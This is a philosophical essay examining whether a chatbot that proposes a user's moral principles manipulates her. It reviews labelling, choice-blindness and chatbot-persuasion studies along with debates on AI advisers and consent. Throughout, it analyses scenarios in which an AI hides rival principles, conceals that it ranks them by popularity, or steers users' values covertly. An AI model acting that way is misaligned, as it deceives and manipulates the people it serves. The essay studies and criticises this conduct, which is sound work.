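On the trickery account, a manipulator tries to put someone in a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief. If accepting A makes it her principle, then her belief that A is her principle is true as soon as she forms it. A human interviewer who made the claim on Monday said something false, but he didn't leave her with a false belief about what she values.

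If the verdict depends on what the interviewer was trying to do, the result is even stranger, because the account would excuse the interviewer who has more power over people. An interviewer who is sure that his claim will come true isn't trying to give her a false belief, while one who says the same words but doubts his influence may be.

A defender could reply that she has a false belief about the past. A defender could also reply that she accepted A for a bad reason, because she was persuaded by the claim that she already held it, which was false at the time. The second reply seems better to me because it explains what went wrong even if A later suits her perfectly. But it doesn't cover the case where an interviewer says only "You are someone who weighs harm against good" and she accepts this because she would like to be such a person.

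### Telling children that they are tidy

In *Attribution versus persuasion as a means for modifying behavior* (1975), Miller, Brickman and Bolen tested whether describing people changes them more than urging them to change. One group of fifth graders repeatedly heard that they were neat and tidy, another group heard that they should be, and a control group heard neither.

Before the experiment, the researchers handed out a written assignment and told the children to put it in the bin. Only 15% of the class that would later be told it was tidy did so, compared with 16% of the class that would be urged to be tidy and 20% of the control class (Cass, 2014). So the description was false of most of the children. After eight days of treatment, the "tidy" class had improved the most. Two weeks later it still used the bin more, while the class that had been urged was slightly below the control class.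 Each condition had only one class, so some other difference between the classes could explain part of this.

A second experiment, on second graders and mathematics, had similar results. Telling children that they were good at maths, or motivated to do well, worked better than persuasion or no treatment, though rewarding them for solving problems also worked well.

Miller, Brickman and Bolen suggest that telling a child "you should be tidy" fails because it implies that the child is not tidy. They think describing the child as tidy works better because it "disguises persuasive intent". If they are right, the description counts as manipulation on the covert account.

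Labels can affect adults too. Kraut (1973), in *Effects of Social Labeling on Giving to Charity*, had canvassers tell some donors that they were charitable. When later asked to give to a second charity, these donors gave more than donors who had received no label. The canvassers also told some of the people who refused the first request that they were uncharitable, and these people later gave less than other refusers. Hearing an accurate but unflattering proposal, such as "You put your own comfort before honesty", might therefore make it more true of the person.

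The philosopher Christian Miller reviews further experiments in *Should You Tell Everyone They're Honest?* (Nautilus, 2018). In one, people who had just heard that they were kind and thoughtful helped a stranger pick up an average of 163.5 dropped cards, compared with 84.4 in the control group. In another, boys labelled as cooperative placed twice as many blocks in a tower-building game as boys labelled as competitive. Many of the boys had forgotten their label by then, so asking people what influenced them would probably miss such effects.

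### Advertisements that people read as descriptions

A label can change how people see themselves even if nobody states it. Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016), in *An Audience of One*, studied advertisements chosen using a person's online behaviour. In one experiment, described in Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself*, people felt more environmentally conscious after seeing such an advertisement for a "green" product, but only if they knew it had been chosen because of their browsing history. Across four studies, the changed self-image also affected whether people intended to buy the product and how they behaved in related matters.

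A value-elicitation system meets this condition by design, since it tells users that it has inferred something about them. But Summers and his colleagues found the effect only when the advertisement had a plausible connection to what the person had done before. This finding looks more like making a person's value definite than giving them a new one. It also means that the proposals most likely to change people may be nearly right ones, which are the hardest to recognise as wrong.

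### A week after false feedback

*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people could come to hold the opposite of an opinion they had expressed. Like the study in the Swedish park, it relied on choice blindness. In two experiments, 140 and 232 people in Sweden marked on a scale from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with 12 political statements. One statement was that the state should take over schools from local councils.

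The experimenter then went through four of the answers with each participant on a tablet. The software had secretly moved two of them to the other side of the scale. Some participants only had to read out each answer and confirm it, while others also had to explain why they held that view. Everyone could change any answer, and participants corrected about half of the reversals. They rated the same statements again on paper a few minutes later and once more after about a week. The table shows how many answers were then on the opposite side of the scale from the original ones:

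| Answers | Minutes later | About a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted reversals, first experiment | 73% | 41% |
| Unaltered answers, first experiment | 11% | 12% |
| Accepted reversals, second experiment | 67% | 47% |
| Unaltered answers, second experiment | 13% | 17% |

These figures exaggerate the effect somewhat, because people tended to accept reversals of opinions they had been less sure of. The software chose at random which answers to reverse, so it is fairer to compare all the reversed answers, including the corrected ones, with the unaltered ones. On that comparison, the reversals shifted opinions by 12 to 13 points at first, and opinions were still shifted by about 5 to 7 points a week later. This change is modest, but it followed a single session, and nobody repeated the false feedback during the week. A personal assistant that wrote messages according to A every day would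 repeat it each time.

Among people who accepted a reversal, those who had explained "their" view had moved about 20 points a week later, compared with about 10 for those who had only confirmed it. How long they talked did not matter. A chatbot that asks the woman why A matters to her may therefore make her more attached to A, even if it asks only to check that she means it.

Strandberg and colleagues see the shift in their participants' opinions as a reasonable conclusion from false evidence, in line with Bem's theory of how people infer their own attitudes. The experiments concerned opinions on policy, and it is still unknown whether false feedback about values could make people more altruistic or fair.

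### Finding a value and deciding on one

Two philosophers have argued that people do not simply discover their values by looking inside themselves. If they did, a proposal that becomes true because a person accepts it would look like contamination of that person's values.

Charles Taylor holds that people's interpretations of themselves help make them who they are, and that putting a vague concern into words shapes it. In his 1977 essay *What Is Human Agency?*, he imagines a man who struggles with overeating and sees it as a matter of dignity. Someone talks him into seeing it only as a question of which choice brings more satisfaction. This changes his experience of the struggle, because how he understood it was part of that experience.

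If Taylor is right, honesty can't require a proposal to leave the woman's values as they were, since even an accurate sentence may change them. But he doesn't think every interpretation is acceptable. Some distort what a person cares about, and the man may have lost sight of something that mattered to him. Likewise, if A makes the woman forget why the doctor's silence troubled her, she has lost something in gaining clarity.

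In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), Richard Moran distinguishes two ways of answering a question about one's own mind. Someone who asks herself whether she believes it will rain will normally think about the weather, and she learns what she believes by making up her mind about the rain. She could also study her own behaviour as a psychologist would. Moran considers a patient in therapy who accepts, on the analyst's evidence, that she feels betrayed, but can't endorse the feeling when she thinks about what happened. She knows about her feeling much as she might know about a stranger's.

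On this view, the woman can make A hers, even if she didn't hold it before, by asking whether deception is wrong only when it does more harm than good and concluding that it is. Telling her "This is the principle behind your judgments" directs her attention instead to her record and the chatbot's reading of it. She may then say yes without having made up her mind about deception.

Moran's account works less well for values that people fail to live by. A manager may sincerely conclude that men and women deserve equal treatment and still favor men for promotion. A system that analyzed his decisions might reveal something about him that his own deliberation would miss, which is a reason to show people a record of their decisions as well.

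### Alfano's defence of false praise

Alfano (2011) argues in *Factitious Virtue* that people should attribute virtues to each other even when the attributions are false. He compares this to a central banker who announces, without any evidence, that the stock market will crash the next day. People sell their shares, and the market crashes. He calls such claims "factitious", meaning that announcing them makes them true.

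He sets three conditions. The praise has to be plausible, since calling Scrooge generous would make him scoff. The person has to understand the virtue correctly. And the praise has to be public, because people also try to meet the expectations of others. A private chat has no audience, so on his theory a chatbot should have less influence than a teacher praising a student in front of a class.

Alfano concedes that the praise never quite comes true. The children act tidily, but they don't acquire tidiness as a stable trait, and the effect needs social reinforcement. Similarly, if the woman would drop A as soon as the chatbot stopped mentioning it, it is doubtful that she holds it.

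Alfano answers the charge that he recommends a noble lie by arguing that the praise is really a disguised command. When someone tells a rich banker "you are so very generous", it may mean that he had better donate his bonus. Commands are neither true nor false, so they can't be lies.

This may work for the banker, who can take the hint, but not for the children. By Alfano's own explanation, they reason from "the teacher says I am tidy" to "I am tidy", which requires them to hear a statement of fact. If they recognised a command, they would be much like the class that was urged to be tidy, where the effect did not last.

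### When the motive is kind and the label works

An influence can be kind and successful and still be manipulative, as the earlier case of the friend who helps a woman stay away from an abusive partner suggests. Its kindness and success may make it less wrong. On Klenk's carelessness account, calling the children tidy would be manipulative if the teacher did it because it works, without caring whether it shows them any reason to use the bin.

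Christian Miller finds the strategy clever but is uneasy about it. In Nautilus, he points out that it requires more than one deception. The speaker has to seem sincere, and anyone committed to the method would also want to keep it secret, because people who know about it will distrust praise. He adds that people who act well only to live up to a label don't have the motive that virtue requires. An honest person, for example, tells the truth because the other person should know it, without first needing to think "I am honest".

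Alfano also considers the best case for labelling, which is that if doctors can acceptably give patients placebos, a kind falsehood about someone's character may be acceptable too. But patients in a drug trial usually know that they might get a placebo, and doctor and patient agree on what getting better means. Teachers and parents can claim similar agreement about tidiness, but nobody can claim it about A and C, because thoughtful people disagree about which of them is right. Even if Alfano's defence succeeds for honesty or courage, it doesn't justify a company choosing between rival views of deception for its users.

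Children may also be a special case because raising them involves shaping values they don't yet have. A parent who says "you're a kind girl" may be expressing a hope that the child will one day share. The woman, however, is an adult who asked what she values, so an answer meant to change her values isn't what she asked for.

### "This is yours" or "you might want to adopt this"

An obvious remedy is for the AI to say "You might want to adopt this principle" instead of "This is your principle". The AI then makes no claim about what she already values, and it invites her to consider whether A is right, as Moran would want.

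"You might want to adopt this" shouldn't always replace the old wording, though. If the user held A all along and has told the chatbot so, the new wording wrongly implies that A is new to her. It is also a recommendation, so she can fairly ask why the chatbot recommends A over C, and "it fits your judgments" doesn't answer her question when both fit. And a user who trusts the chatbot may adopt whatever it suggests.

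The chatbot should word its proposal to match the evidence. If her verdicts on separating cases support A over the known rivals, it can say that A seems to describe how she judges. If she can't decide about the doctor, it can say that her view of his case is still open, and that A would allow his silence while C would forbid it. If she has condemned him, it should say that adopting A would mean changing her mind about him.

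Fewer people will probably accept principles worded this way. Developers could measure the difference by showing the same principles to two randomly chosen groups of users, one with the sentence "This is yours" and the other with "You might want to adopt this". They could also ask both groups about the doctor before the proposal and again a month later, to see which wording changed more people's verdicts.

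## What separates help with reflection from manipulation

If developers ran that comparison and found that "This is yours" changed twice as many verdicts on the doctor as "You might want to adopt this", they would know which sentence had more influence. They still couldn't tell whether either one manipulated anybody, because people also change their verdicts when they hear a good argument.

### How far a conversation can move people

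Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built two chatbots on GPT-4o, a deontological one that judged acts by rules and duties and a utilitarian one that judged them by their consequences for everyone's well-being. The contrast resembles the one between C (facts that someone has a claim to) and A (more harm than good).

In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas on their own. A week later, they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the chatbots, assigned at random, and judged each case again after two or three exchanges about it. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 once more without a chatbot.

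Every dilemma describes a harmful act. In ten of them the act does enough good that a utilitarian would allow it, while a deontologist would still reject it. In the other ten it does too little good, so both would reject it. From the share of acts a person rejects in each set, the researchers calculated two scores:

U = (share rejected when the act does too little good) − (share rejected when it does enough)

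D = (share rejected when it does enough good) / (1 − U)

Someone who rejects nine of the acts that do too little good and five of those that do enough has a utilitarian score of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and a deontological score of 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. Because the scores are separate, a person can become more utilitarian without becoming less deontological. That is roughly what happened, since each chatbot raised the score that matched its own principles and left the other about where it was. The table shows how far apart the two groups were afterwards, in standard deviations:

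| Score | Right after the discussion | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Utilitarian | 0.98 | 0.73 |

These are large differences for a single session. Lyu and colleagues conclude that participants had internalised the arguments and weren't just going along with the chatbot. That may be right, but the dilemmas were the same each time, so someone who remembered what the chatbot had said about a case, or their own final judgment of it, could repeat their answer without having changed their general outlook.

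A second experiment, with 274 Americans, added a control group that judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. It also asked about 11 proposed policies, including abortion rights, mandatory vaccination and limits on gun ownership. The deontological chatbot raised people's deontological scores by 0.77 standard deviations compared with the control group, and this rise was associated with a lower intention to vote for all 11 policies. The utilitarian chatbot raised utilitarian scores by 0.67, with no such effect on policy views. Lyu and colleagues had predicted this difference. All the policies were new, so people anxious not to do wrong may prefer to leave things as they are, whereas people who judge by consequences can disagree about what the consequences will be. The link to policies is less certain than the change in scores because it rests on a correlation, and talking to the chatbot could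 have affected people's policy views in some other way.

Those chatbots favored a side, but the ones Rahman and colleagues used had neutral instructions and still temporarily shifted people's priorities towards personal interests. Most of the shift came from people giving more weight to values such as achievement and power, while their stated concern for others hardly fell. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all moved people in the same direction. How much participants liked or trusted the chatbot did not predict how far their priorities shifted, so asking users whether a system seemed fair would probably not have revealed the shift.

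A shift that lasts only minutes still matters if someone records the person's values during that time. Rahman and colleagues warn that a value profile collected straight after a chat may partly reflect the chat. Moral Graph Elicitation wrote its values cards at the end of an interview with a chatbot, when this could happen. Asking people again a few days later would help show which parts of a card last.

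### Why neither movement nor neutrality settles it

An effect size combines people who changed their views for very different reasons. One participant may have become more utilitarian because the chatbot pointed out a death she hadn't taken into account. Another may have followed the chatbot because he assumed a computer must be impartial. Both raise the average, but the first learned something relevant to the case, while the second was mistaken about the source. Whether participants knew that their chatbot favored one side would also matter. Lyu and colleagues worry about covert "moral engineering", the shaping of people's moral beliefs through a system's design, and much of the concern is that the shaping is hidden.

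A system can also be manipulative without changing what a person chooses. An interviewer who shows the woman only A has still hidden B (the deceiver's own gain) and C, even if she would have picked A anyway.

A developer can instruct a model to be neutral, and its replies can still favor one option through what they mention first and how much space they give it. One dilemma in the study by Rahman and colleagues was about a better-paid job in another city and a partner who likes the current city. A reply could spend three sentences on the career and one on the partner without recommending anything. But the people who chatted spent about four minutes longer on the task than those who read a fixed text, so they may have thought harder about what the person asking for advice wanted. In that case, the shift would be a result of reflection rather than manipulation.

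To tell help with reflection from manipulation, an observer has to look at the process. In *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants*, O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer (2022) describe a process that might be helpful. An assistant finds patterns in a person's judgments, states the principles that seem to lie behind them, and points out apparent conflicts, so that the person can consider whether she wants to endorse those principles. They also warn that outside influences on the assistant are inescapable and that users may adopt beliefs without adequate reasons. Philosophers have proposed several criteria that might keep the help and exclude these dangers.

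### Taking part in the reasoning

Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, imagines a personal AI adviser that keeps one model of its user as they are and another of the person they would like to be, and gives advice meant to bring the two closer together. But suppose the adviser suggests that a vegetarian decline a meat dish, and the user replies that they don't care about vegetarianism. The adviser may have misread them, they may have changed, or they may be making excuses because the dish smells good. If the adviser always believes the user, it will accept every excuse, but if it never does, it will hold them to values they have outgrown.

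Lang proposes "co-reasoning", in which an AI adviser and its user owe each other reasons. An adviser that doubts what the user says has to explain why, and the explanation has to match how it actually reached that doubt. The user has to explain what has changed, but doesn't have to defend the new value itself. The more sudden and unexplained the change, the more explanation the adviser may ask for. Lang thinks this protects people against "value hijacking", because they keep deliberating and make the decisions themselves.

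Requiring people to take part rules out some bad systems, such as one that rewrites a user's profile overnight. But people can take part in every step and still end up where someone else wanted them. Lyu's participants discussed all 20 dilemmas and made each final judgment themselves, yet they moved towards whatever principles the researchers had supplied. In the Swedish experiments on reversed political answers, people who explained the reversed answer as their own view shifted further than people who only confirmed it. Socratic questioning also persuades people through their own answers.

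The burden of proof is a further problem when the adviser itself proposed the value. Say the woman accepts A on Monday and announces on Friday that it was never hers. Lang would treat "never" as a sign that the adviser misread her, and would have the adviser defer to her if she offers enough evidence. She may have little to offer beyond a feeling that the doctor did wrong, while the adviser has her six verdicts and her acceptance of A. If the adviser leaves its model unchanged whenever the discussion is inconclusive, as Lang recommends, it will tend to keep whatever it proposed first. It would be fairer to put the burden on the adviser for any principle it suggested, and to ignore evidence from after the suggestion, including her acceptance.

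Lang recognizes that an adviser's false claim about a user can come true because the user believes it. He proposes a cautious default in which the adviser makes only factual claims, in the least biasing words available, and lets users choose more forceful advice.

### Who controls the adviser

Queloz (2025), in *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas*, objects that this neglects power. He starts from the political theorist Judith Shklar's "liberalism of fear", which puts preventing the worst abuses before achieving the greatest good. If a company or a government can shape the adviser, reasoning with it doesn't protect the user from them. The user and the adviser are also not equals in an argument. When a user disowns a value, the adviser can always answer that the user felt differently on 132 earlier occasions, and most people couldn't check.

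In his reply, *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, Lang (2025) agrees that this would be hard to resist but thinks it should be. If 30 friends and relatives told someone that her latest opinion was out of character, or if her own diary showed that it was, she ought to take that seriously.

Comparing the adviser's evidence to a diary or to friends' impressions makes it look more reliable than it is. Unlike a diary, which contains every entry, the adviser chooses which occasions to mention, and 132 occasions out of 140 are much stronger evidence than 132 out of 2,000. Friends also form their impressions more or less separately, whereas a single model that misreads irony will misread it all 132 times. Even an accurate count shows only what the user thought in the past, and it would look the same the day after the user really changed their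 mind.

Lang argues that a properly built adviser would limit outside control because it has a "single intake valve", meaning that once it is paired with a user, it takes in information only from that user. Third parties could then influence it only through its basic assumptions about logic, evidence and how values change. He grants that it would be hard to verify whether a company had kept to this design.

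The system had already learned from other users to show people D (deception is wrong unless it is a kindness to the person deceived) before the woman used it, so limiting it to her words from then on would not necessarily remove its bias towards D. The principles in Lyu's chatbots were also there before the first message. Such a system isn't truly personalised by Lang's definition, but the woman would have no way of telling it from one that is.

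Queloz proposes three political constraints. Preventing domination takes priority, the public must be able to challenge the norms an adviser follows, and some civic burdens can't be turned into personal projects. He adds the last because he worries that an adviser will treat an injustice as something for the user to overcome through self-improvement. Lang accepts the first constraint, and accepts the second with some reservations about democratic control. He rejects building civic burdens into the adviser because an adviser that pushed them on users who don't share them would no longer be personal.

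For systems that propose values, public challenge is the most useful of the three. The woman sees one conversation, in which D may look like a reasonable guess, but someone who could read the selection rule or compare thousands of conversations would see that the system puts D first whenever it can.

### Reasons to doubt the proposal

Another criterion is what information the system gives people about its weaknesses. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, point out that damage to a shovel is visible and an aircraft has warning lights, while AI output usually looks the same whether it is reliable or not. They recommend building in "defeaters", information that gives users a reason to doubt a result. Some defeaters count against the system's reliability, such as a warning that a case is unlike anything in its training data. Others support a different conclusion. For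 example, a program that flags possible opioid addicts from their prescriptions may count painkillers bought for a sick pet, so it should highlight prescriptions from vets.

When an AI proposes a principle, it can easily add information about how reliable the proposal is, such as "I have only six of your judgments, and they are all about deception," and information that supports another conclusion, such as "Principle C fits them just as well." A chatbot that mirrors a user's views and mentions only the judgments that fit its proposal provides neither.

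Such a warning has to vary with the case. Findeis and colleagues' software attaches the same caution to every constitution it writes, which is honest but doesn't help users judge which constitutions to distrust most. Buijsman and colleagues also concede that there is little evidence so far on how well defeaters work.

For values, they add the condition that a change can be authentic only if the person could in principle become aware of it, since otherwise they can't judge whether it suits them. They cite an experiment in which people wrote about social media with the help of a biased AI assistant. Only 10% noticed the bias when it agreed with their own opinion, and 30% when it didn't. Afterwards, those who had used the assistant tended to share its opinion. A change in values may therefore fail this condition even when everything is visible on the screen, because the bias is spread over many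 small suggestions. A system that proposes values could help by showing the woman her earlier verdict on the doctor next to her new one.

But a person can be aware of a change in her view without having good reasons for it. She could know that she has gone from condemning the doctor to excusing him and still not know that the chatbot chose A because it was popular.

### A change people can steer

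In *Premise one* and the essays that follow it, Ammann (2023) argues that people's values really can change, and that how a change comes about makes it legitimate or illegitimate. Judging the new values themselves can't settle whether the change was legitimate, because a person's standards can change along with their values, as with the woman and A.

Ammann illustrates this with three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening and going to concerts until he enjoys it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological techniques to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion about jazz at first, but a recommendation system keeps showing videos about its joys. Daniel's change is legitimate and Elsa's isn't, because Daniel has much more say in the process and can more easily slow, stop or redirect it. Finley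 falls somewhere in between. Nobody forces Finley to watch the videos, but the system mainly serves the company's interests and may make it harder to stop watching.

The woman's case partly resembles both Daniel's and Finley's. She went looking for her principle, as Daniel went looking for jazz, but a company's software chose what she found.

One objection is that some good changes can't be interrupted. A reader of the essays compared them to crossing a hanging bridge where stopping halfway is dangerous. Ammann accepts that the criterion will sometimes rule out a change for the better. It would even forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless the button somehow made the change legitimate for each person. Giving up world peace would be a great loss, but the objection is much weaker against a view about deception, because nothing bad happens to someone who stops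 halfway through deciding between A and C.

A more serious difficulty is that people can steer only if they notice that something is going wrong. Ammann draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who argues that stating a value explicitly can narrow it. People attend to what they value, and a precise statement sharply limits what they think deserves attention. When schools sum up education in a grade average, students and teachers focus on what the grades measure and lose sight of curiosity or wisdom. They are then less likely to notice that the grades leave something out, and they can't correct the omission without noticing it.

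A values card could do the same to the woman. With A written down as her principle, she will judge a lie by asking who gets hurt, and may stop asking the question behind C, whether somebody had a claim to the facts. She can reconsider A whenever she likes, but if an assistant also writes her messages according to it, she will meet fewer of the situations that might have made her doubt it. Even an accurate card can have this effect, and it would be absurd to call every written statement of a value manipulation. But the effect is a reason for the system to bring up a separating case from time to time instead of waiting for her to complain.

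### Changing one feature at a time

The criteria are easier to compare on versions of the proposal that differ in a single feature. Suppose the chatbot recommends A to the woman because, among users with the same six verdicts, more people accept A than B or C. In the full version, it does three things besides recommending A:

- It shows her B and C and says that they fit equally well.
- It lets her change any verdict, and reword or drop the principle, now or later.
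- It says that it recommends A because users accept it most often.

Each of the other versions leaves out only one of these. The table shows how they do on Lang's, Buijsman and colleagues', and Ammann's criteria, and on Queloz's demand for public challenge, assuming that whatever the chatbot tells her about its rule is also public.

| Version | Does she take part in the reasoning? | Does she get reasons to doubt A? | Can she steer the change? | Can others challenge the rule? |
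|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rivals hidden | Partly: she can question A but not compare it | Some: she knows that popularity decided, but not what lost | Partly: she can drop A but sees nothing to put in its place | Yes |
| No revision | No: her objections change nothing | Yes | No, once she has answered | Yes |
| Rule not stated | Partly: the chatbot keeps back its real reason | Some: she sees B and C but has no reason to discount the advice | Mostly | No |

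The criteria disagree most about the version without revision. The woman knows everything she needs to doubt A, but she can't act on it after her first answer. This version is a poor aid to reflection because it locks her verdicts before she has seen where they lead, but it isn't obviously manipulative. It conceals nothing and gives her no false belief, so it isn't manipulation on the covert and trickery accounts. It would count as pressure if she had to choose one of the three to continue. A process can be bad at helping people reflect without manipulating them.

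When the chatbot doesn't state its rule, the result is nearly the reverse. She can compare the principles, change her mind and come back next month, so little is wrong on Ammann's criterion, except that a company's interests are behind the recommendation, as they were in Finley's case. Lang's criterion is stricter. If she asks why the chatbot recommends A and it answers that consequences matter morally, it has given her an argument for A, perhaps a good one, but not the reason for the recommendation. She may then mistake a popularity ranking for a judgment about her. On Klenk's carelessness account, choosing A by popularity is careless in the full version too. If anything redeems the full version, it is that the rest of the screen shows her reasons for and against A and how little weight the recommendation deserves.

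Hiding the rivals is the change that matters most for manipulation, because it affects what she believes about her own judgments. A friend who says over dinner "I think you only mind lies that hurt someone" also mentions no rivals, but few people would object. The friend has no list to hide, and she doesn't expect a friend to have searched for alternatives, as she may expect of a chatbot that offers to identify her principle.

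The features also depend on each other. In the version with hidden rivals, the chatbot still tells her that it chose A because more users accept it, so she can work out that there were other candidates and ask to see them. If it leaves out B, C and the rule, she loses that clue, and an invitation to revise is worth very little because she has no reason to use it. A company could add a button labelled "You can change this at any time" to the silent version, report that hardly anyone pressed it, and take this as proof that users were happy with A.

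## Whether agreeing to the process makes the influence acceptable

A company could also ask for permission first. Before the woman gives any verdicts, the chatbot might say, "I will work out your values from what you tell me and suggest them to you. Is that all right?" She presses "I agree". If she later complains that it steered her towards A (more harm than good), the company can point out that she agreed.

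### What consent does

Competent adults have rights over their bodies and property, and other people have a duty not to interfere with either. Consent releases someone from that duty. *Lies, Control, and Consent* (Bromwich and Millum, 2018) uses the example of ear piercing. A customer who asks for it gives permission only to this piercer and only for her ears. She leaves other details open, such as whether the piercer uses a gun or a straight needle. Her consent also has conditions she doesn't mention, such as that the equipment be sterile.

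*Manipulation in the Enrollment of Research Participants* (Mandava and Millum, 2013) holds that consent is valid only if a person is capable of deciding, receives the relevant information, understands certain facts about what she is agreeing to, decides voluntarily, and indicates her consent. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* requires her to understand only that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is being asked to agree to. The woman's answer to the chatbot's question may not meet even this standard, because she may think she is agreeing to a report about herself when the system actually ranks sentences by how many users accept them.

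Philosophers disagree about how far the unspoken limits on consent extend. Tom Dougherty thinks people consent only to what they intend to allow, so a hidden deal breaker voids consent. Suppose Courtney lets Candace store antique skis in her basement, and neither knows that the skis once belonged to Stalin. Courtney would have refused if she had known. On Dougherty's view, she has not consented, though Candace is blameless. Bromwich and Millum object that this view would oblige people to search for each other's deal breakers and would count many cases of mere regret as cases without consent. They look instead at whether the person asking for consent disclosed information honestly.

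The company is in a worse position than Candace on both views. It knows its own selection rule, and it can guess that someone who wants to find out what she values would object to a popularity ranking.

### A magic show, a hypnotist and a negotiation

"She agreed to it" can mean that the influence was not manipulation at all, or that it was manipulation but did her no wrong.

At a magic show, the magician draws everyone's eyes to his right hand while his left hides the coin. The spectators bought tickets for this, but they don't see how he does it and couldn't easily find out, so the influence is still covert, and it still misdirects their attention. Their consent makes the trick harmless fun, but it doesn't make it any less of a trick. In *Penn Jillette*, Shah quotes Jillette as saying that "once you give your consent, the morality changes". That consent covers only the trick, so it wouldn't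 permit the magician to steal the spectators' wallets.

In *Autonomy and Manipulation*, Aylsworth describes Samantha, who has tried everything to stop smoking and goes to a hypnotist. The hypnotist succeeds by exploiting an unconscious fear. Aylsworth still calls this manipulation but doubts that it undermines her autonomy. He relies on John Christman's theory, on which a desire is autonomous if the person did not resist the way it developed, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention to it. Her reflection must also be minimally rational, free of self-deception, and not inhibited by outside factors.

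The words "would not have resisted" also cover cases where the person never consented to the method. Ricardo tells a news website that he wants to read more varied views, then keeps reading the same partisan outlets. The site shows him advertisements that subtly link varied reading with sex appeal, which he unconsciously craves, and his habits change. Aylsworth says only that Ricardo might accept this process if he learned about it. That makes his case much weaker than Samantha's, because the website's operators are guessing what he would accept and profit from assuming he would accept more.

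In a negotiation, a practised buyer doesn't believe a seller who says "this is my final offer". The shared expectation of bluffing may prevent the manipulation altogether, because the buyer forms no false belief. His knowledge protects him, and he would be just as hard to fool if he had never agreed to any bluffing. Other tactics, such as playing on his ego, can work even when he expects them, and hardly anyone explicitly agrees to those. An employee who needs a rise can't easily decline to negotiate, so taking part is poor evidence of consent. For Greenspan, the problem with manipulation is unfair terms of social exchange. Two experienced dealers who both bluff may be on fair terms, but the woman isn't bargaining with the chatbot and has no tricks of her own to use on it.

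### Is there a wrong left over once a right is waived?

Sophie Gibert's theory gives consent the most power. In the opening of *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation* (*Philosophy & Public Affairs*, 2023, reproduced by Soziopolis), she rejects the common view that manipulation is wrong because of what it does to a person's reasoning. On her "Reductive View", manipulation is wrong if, only if, and because it infringes some other right against interference. *Manipulation in Work and Play* (Parmer 2024) describes some of her examples. In one, a saleswoman shows a customer expensive suits first so that the ties seem cheap. In another, a basketball player taunts an opponent for playing it safe so that he tries something rash. Both make someone reason worse, but Gibert thinks neither does anything wrong.

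If she is right, a person who waives the infringed right should have no complaint. In the silent version, where the interviewer shows only A, the obvious candidate is a right not to be misled. Gibert appeals to this right in a case about three friends. Molly truthfully tells Tom, who isn't tall, that Sue has only ever dated tall men. She hopes he will conclude that Sue isn't interested and go out with Molly instead. Like Molly, the interviewer misleads by saying something true and leaving out the rest. But if the woman had told him, "Show me one principle and keep the others to yourself," she would have waived that right for B and C.

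Parmer defends the presumption that manipulation is wrong by default, meaning that it always needs a justification. He finds it suspicious that Gibert recognises a right against being misled but none against being manipulated. People also often complain about manipulation, and Gibert would have to explain why they so often misdescribe what bothers them.

Gibert points out that nobody owes an apology to a hostage taker whom a negotiator tricks into surrendering. Parmer replies that nobody owes him one for locking him up either, though locking people up is plainly wrong by default. This is a good reply, but Parmer's claim that the examples from sport, law and bargaining are morally controversial is less persuasive, because many people see nothing wrong with a bluff at poker. His fallback is that the conventions of a competition can make such tactics permissible when they serve goods that the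 players share.

The two views are closer on consent than they look. Cutting someone open is wrong by default, but a patient's consent makes surgery permissible. Parmer could likewise accept that consent cancels the wrong of manipulation. The views differ when the influence goes beyond what the person agreed to. Gibert then has to identify a right that the excess infringed, whereas Parmer only has to show that the excess was manipulative. No consent screen will list every tactic that a trained system may pick up, so on Parmer's view the company has to justify the ones it left out.

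### Manipulation that people might welcome

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sarah Buss (2005) argues that the duty not to manipulate has little to do with autonomy. She says that manipulators usually leave the choice to the other person, and that an autonomous person wouldn't reject all manipulation, because some of it is harmless or even valuable. Her main example is romantic love, which people often cultivate through manipulation and perhaps couldn't cultivate without it.

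Defenders of autonomy can answer that false beliefs reduce one kind of autonomy by making it harder for people to achieve the ends they have chosen. They can also say that any manipulation an autonomous person would accept isn't wrongful. Courtship isn't always innocent, either. In *Much Ado About Truth*, Martin and Strudler consider much seduction fundamentally deceptive, as when Smith gets Jones into bed by lying about being in love.

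Even if Buss is right about courtship, it doesn't follow that people would welcome the same treatment from a chatbot that offers to tell them what they value. Someone may enjoy not knowing whether a suitor's casual manner is an act, but that kind of uncertainty would be a defect in a description of her own values.

### When manipulation produces the consent

Medical ethics deals with a different problem, in which manipulation comes before consent and helps to produce it. Mandava and Millum describe Dr Khan, who is recruiting patients for a drug trial. A colleague advises him to put on his white coat, make them wait, and ask them from behind his desk, because patients don't like to say no to doctors.

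Many medical ethicists hold that manipulated consent is invalid. Faden and Beauchamp think it depends on the degree of control. They place influences on a spectrum from persuasion to coercion, with manipulation spread along the whole of it, and only the substantially controlling kinds invalidate consent. Mandava and Millum complain that this theory comes with no criteria for telling which kinds those are. They propose their own division, which also works for a company's sign-up screen:

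| Kind of manipulation | Mandava and Millum's example | A sign-up screen | Is the consent valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | Bill sells Anne a broken bike and says it is in perfect shape | Promises the best-fitting principle but shows the most popular one | No |
| Motivational | A Hare Krishna gives a passer-by a flower, then asks for a donation | Gives her a free gift, then asks for her chat history | Yes |
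| Circumstantial | Peter "forgets" his wallet, so John pays for dinner | Advertises a short quiz, then asks for her chat history before showing the result | Yes |

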